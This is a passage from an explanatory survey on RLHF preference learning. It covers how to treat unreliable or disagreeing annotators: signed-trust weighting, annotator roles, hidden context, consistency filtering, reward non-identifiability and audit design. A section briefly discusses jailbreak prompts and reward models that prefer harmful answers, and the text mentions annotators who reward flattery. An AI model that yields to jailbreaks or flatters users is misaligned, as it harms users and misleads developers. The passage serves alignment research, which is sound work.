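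Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each annotator's reward formula, takes the median of each coefficient across annotators, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The possible gain from lying shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator. This result requires that policies can adjust every feature independently, which isn't possible if, for example, more detailed answers are always longer.

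Payment can help when annotators aren't trying hard enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare a fixed bonus for passing a quality check with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Both schemes fall short of what a company could achieve by observing quality directly. With the fixed bonus, this shortfall shrinks at the same slow rate as the uncertainty about who passes a gold-question test. With proportional pay, checking a hundred times as many answers makes it a hundred times smaller, and no other contract improves faster. One of their proposed checks measures whether annotators are consistent with themselves, which can expose random clicking but would not catch an annotator who always prefers flattery.

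## Is a disagreeing evaluator unreliable, or does it want something else?

Whether an annotator who always prefers flattery is making a mistake depends on what the developers want to learn from that person. The methods described so far assume a single true reward R* and treat every lasting difference from it as bias, so they cannot distinguish an evaluator who wants something else from one who is wrong.

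### Three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may give *evidence* about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have *authority*, a say in how the system behaves that counts even when the designers disagree. The examples in the table are Coyne's.

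| Role | Example | What disagreement means | Does weighting by reliability make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Someone has misread the designers | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of medicine correct? | Someone is wrong | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? | Views differ | Only for guesses about other people's views |
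| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on a political controversy? | People want different things | No |

In the extension role, reliability means agreement with the designers. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which suits the extension role.

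A method for measuring what a community thinks should report how opinions are split. If 30% of people find a lyric offensive, concluding "not offensive" with 99% confidence loses that information. Developers can still correct for an unrepresentative panel by giving more weight to underrepresented groups.

When annotators have authority, their answers count because of who they are. Coyne suggests that they must be a random or representative group whose answers the developers have agreed to be bound by. Giving an annotator less weight for disagreeing then takes away part of their vote, and giving them negative weight counts their vote for the other side. Developers can still discard answers that express no view, such as random clicks.

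Real projects often mix the roles. A developer might recruit a representative panel and then remove the members who disagree with the designers, which defeats the purpose of recruiting it. A label such as "harmless" can also cover factual, social and political questions. Coyne therefore recommends separating these questions and choosing the evaluators' role for each.

### When 30% of annotators want the opposite

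Suppose 70% of annotators want brief answers from a chatbot and 30% want detailed ones. Everyone picks their preferred style 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. A signed-trust model such as TriTrust-PBRL can fit these choices perfectly by setting the reward for brief answers 2 higher than for detailed ones, then giving the majority a trust weight of +1 and the minority a weight of −1. A model with a separate reward for each group fits them equally well, with brief answers 2 higher for the majority and 2 lower for the minority. We therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether the minority are adversaries or people who like detail.

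The choice of model still affects the chatbot. Training usually penalises a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. Liu and colleagues explain that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the response's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The table assumes that τ is 1 and that the chatbot originally gives brief and detailed answers equally often.

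| Method | Lead of brief answers | Brief answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Signed trust | 2 | 88% |
| Average of the separate rewards | 0.8 | 69% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry, all labels pooled | 0.63 | 65% |
| Separate rewards, matched to each user | 2 for the majority, −2 for the minority | 88% for the majority, 12% for the minority |

The signed-trust model behaves as if everyone wanted brief answers, because it counts each minority vote for detail as a vote for brevity. Without the penalty, the first three methods would lead to brief answers every time, so inverting the minority's votes would make no difference here. It would matter if the minority had more at stake. If a detailed answer were worth 5 to each of them and a brief one were worth 2 to everyone else, detail would be slightly better on average (1.5 against 1.4), but the signed-trust model would still choose brevity.

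Learning a separate reward for each annotator takes a lot of data unless the rewards share some structure. In one model that Liu and colleagues describe, each annotator's reward formula is a mixture of a few basic ones. Suppose a language model represents each response with 4,096 numbers. Separate formulas for 227 annotators would need about 930,000 coefficients, while mixtures of five basic formulas would need about 21,600.

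Separate rewards have the opposite weakness to signed trust, because they treat every consistent error as a preference, even a saboteur's. They also don't help with decisions that apply to everyone, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse, because someone still has to combine the rewards. That is difficult partly because strength of preference is hard to compare. An annotator who chooses the more detailed answer 99% of the time may care a great deal about detail, or may just be careful.

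### What pooled comparisons reward

Most preference learning ignores who gave each label. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry method ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others.

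A Borda count can depend on which other responses are available. Suppose 70% of annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D, and 30% rank them B, C, D, A.

| Responses compared | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 70% | 65% | A |
| A, B, C, D | 70% | 77% | B |

Everyone thinks D is worse than B, so adding D gives B enough extra wins to come first, even though most annotators still prefer A to B.

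Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how comparisons can hide what matters to a minority. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users have high incomes. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 point to each of the 80% of users with high incomes and +10 to each of the others. The average effect is +1.2. If it were worth only +1 to the others, the average would be −0.6, but 80% of votes would go against mentioning it in both cases. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Ordinary preference learning does recover it if hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to every response.

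Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. The two sets conflict on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The annotators had different instructions, so neither group was wrong, but a method for detecting unreliable sources could easily flag one group as unreliable.

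| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreaks where it prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Range of scores, using the bottom 1% | Both | 13% | 66% |

Learning the range of scores without using it made the model slightly worse, so the improvement comes from being cautious where scores vary widely. But careless labelling and conflicting values can both widen the range, so we can't tell the cause from the width alone.

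### Does inconsistency reveal error?

Asking people the same question twice can expose random clicking without singling out those who prefer brief answers or those who prefer detailed ones. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in existing data. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

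The second case comes from PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*. They asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Few prompts had close equivalents, so Ghafouri and colleagues also measured inconsistency indirectly:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy. A prompt got a theme only if all three agreed.
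2. For each person and theme with at least five prompts, the researchers calculated the variance of that person's ratings.
3. They divided it by the average variance of randomly chosen sets of the same size from the same person's ratings.

A ratio near 0 means a person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. A ratio of 1 means their ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

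This interpretation is doubtful because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Someone who judges only by severity might rate five increasingly dangerous prompts in every theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Their ratio would be about 1, even though their view is coherent. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20 would have a ratio of 0. The measure therefore favours people who judge by topic.

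The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is linked to more permissive judgements. But people who regard a whole topic as dangerous would also give high ratings and be classed as consistent, so part of the gap may reflect a different way of judging harm. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the average by only about 6.6 points.

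Filtering can also change the majority's verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure appears to combine two tests. Keeping only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. A developer would use the first filter, which changed about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since Ghafouri and colleagues report no comparison with a randomly chosen half.

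Developers can't avoid the problem by screening people in advance, because age, education, politics, personality and other traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. Li and colleagues had found that such traits also explained only 2.3% of the variation in the harm ratings themselves, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. In the inconsistency model, lasting differences between people accounted for only about 11% of the remaining variance and differences between themes for about half, so a single reliability score per person would miss most of that variance.

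Even a perfect consistency test can't separate differences in values from differences in how annotators interpret the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both can be consistent, and they may even share the same values. In that case, clearer instructions would be better than learning separate rewards or giving either annotator's feedback less weight.

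### Can behaviour separate values from errors?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can never show whether an agent is unreliable or wants something else. In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want money and think, from the odds, that her strong hand will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations, but they imply opposite rewards.

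In general, a person's policy π results from a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. Three trivial explanations always work:

- The person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite.
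- The person wants nothing and acts out of habit.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can build each trivial explanation from the policy, so no other explanation can be much simpler. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite. This extends the sign ambiguity of trust weights to every possible kind of bias. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of human values and biases is much more complex than the trivial explanations.

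A learner that maximises the reward needs the right split of what it observes, because opposite rewards can predict the same past behaviour and still lead to opposite actions. This answers the objection that a similar argument would produce trivial splits between laws and starting conditions in physics, where simplicity works well. Physicists mainly need correct predictions, and any split that gives them will do.

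Armstrong and Mindermann themselves think modest assumptions about people could be enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores one option, which is to start by treating people as roughly rational and let the data correct this. Economists make stronger assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which people's beliefs are accurate and the reward of one action in each situation is known. These known rewards serve the same purpose as audits. With ten situations and four actions, there are 30 independent choice probabilities, just enough to solve for the 30 unknown rewards.

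An observer who knows the form of a person's bias can sometimes learn more from their behaviour than if the person were rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so the observer learns nothing about those rewards from their choices. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

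A learner can also intervene instead of just watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, for one kind of bias, a learner can't tell from observation alone whether the bias or the environment caused a person's behaviour. For another kind, in which people keep confirming what they already believe, the learner can find out by intervening. The evidence comes from simulations, and some of these interventions may reveal nothing about the first kind of bias.

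### Who chooses the audits?

Audits provide outside information that agreement can't, so whoever chooses them has great influence over the result. Suppose most annotators prefer brief answers, a minority prefers detailed ones, and each audit adds 1 more to one side's loss than to the other's. At the audit algorithm's usual learning rate of 0.5, ten audits that treat brevity as correct reduce the minority's weight from 30% to 0.3%. If the audits treat detail as correct instead, the algorithm still works as intended, but it reduces the majority's weight from 70% to 1.5%.

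Coyne regards gold labels written by the designers as a clear sign of the extension role. This is fine if the designers openly want annotators to apply company policy. But a company might advertise a representative panel while using its own labels to decide who stays on it. The company would then keep control while seeming to share responsibility with the public, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

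Fixing the rules before collecting any feedback prevents designers from looking at who disagrees with them and then writing a test that those people will fail. It also lets outsiders examine the rules before they affect anyone, and stops a biased majority from voting to change the standard that would expose its bias. The case for fixed rules is strongest on questions of fact, such as the right dose of a drug, where an annotator's wishes don't change the answer.

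Fixed rules can preserve their designers' mistakes. If a rule overlooks a harm that mainly affects a small group, members of that group who report the harm will fail the audit and lose influence over everything else they judge. A rule can also become outdated or apply to cases its designers didn't foresee. On contested questions, fixing a rule in advance settles the dispute before anyone with a stake in it has had a say.

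Some of these problems shrink if the designers don't write the rules alone. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by written principles, which the developers normally choose. Coyne describes a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group, chosen for example to be representative, selects the principles. Audits based on such principles would extend that group's judgement instead of the designers'. Developers could also fix the procedure for changing rules while leaving the rules themselves open to appeal. And they could let a failed factual audit lower an annotator's weight only on factual questions, though audits of easily checked facts would then no longer help to identify people who are dishonest about everything else.
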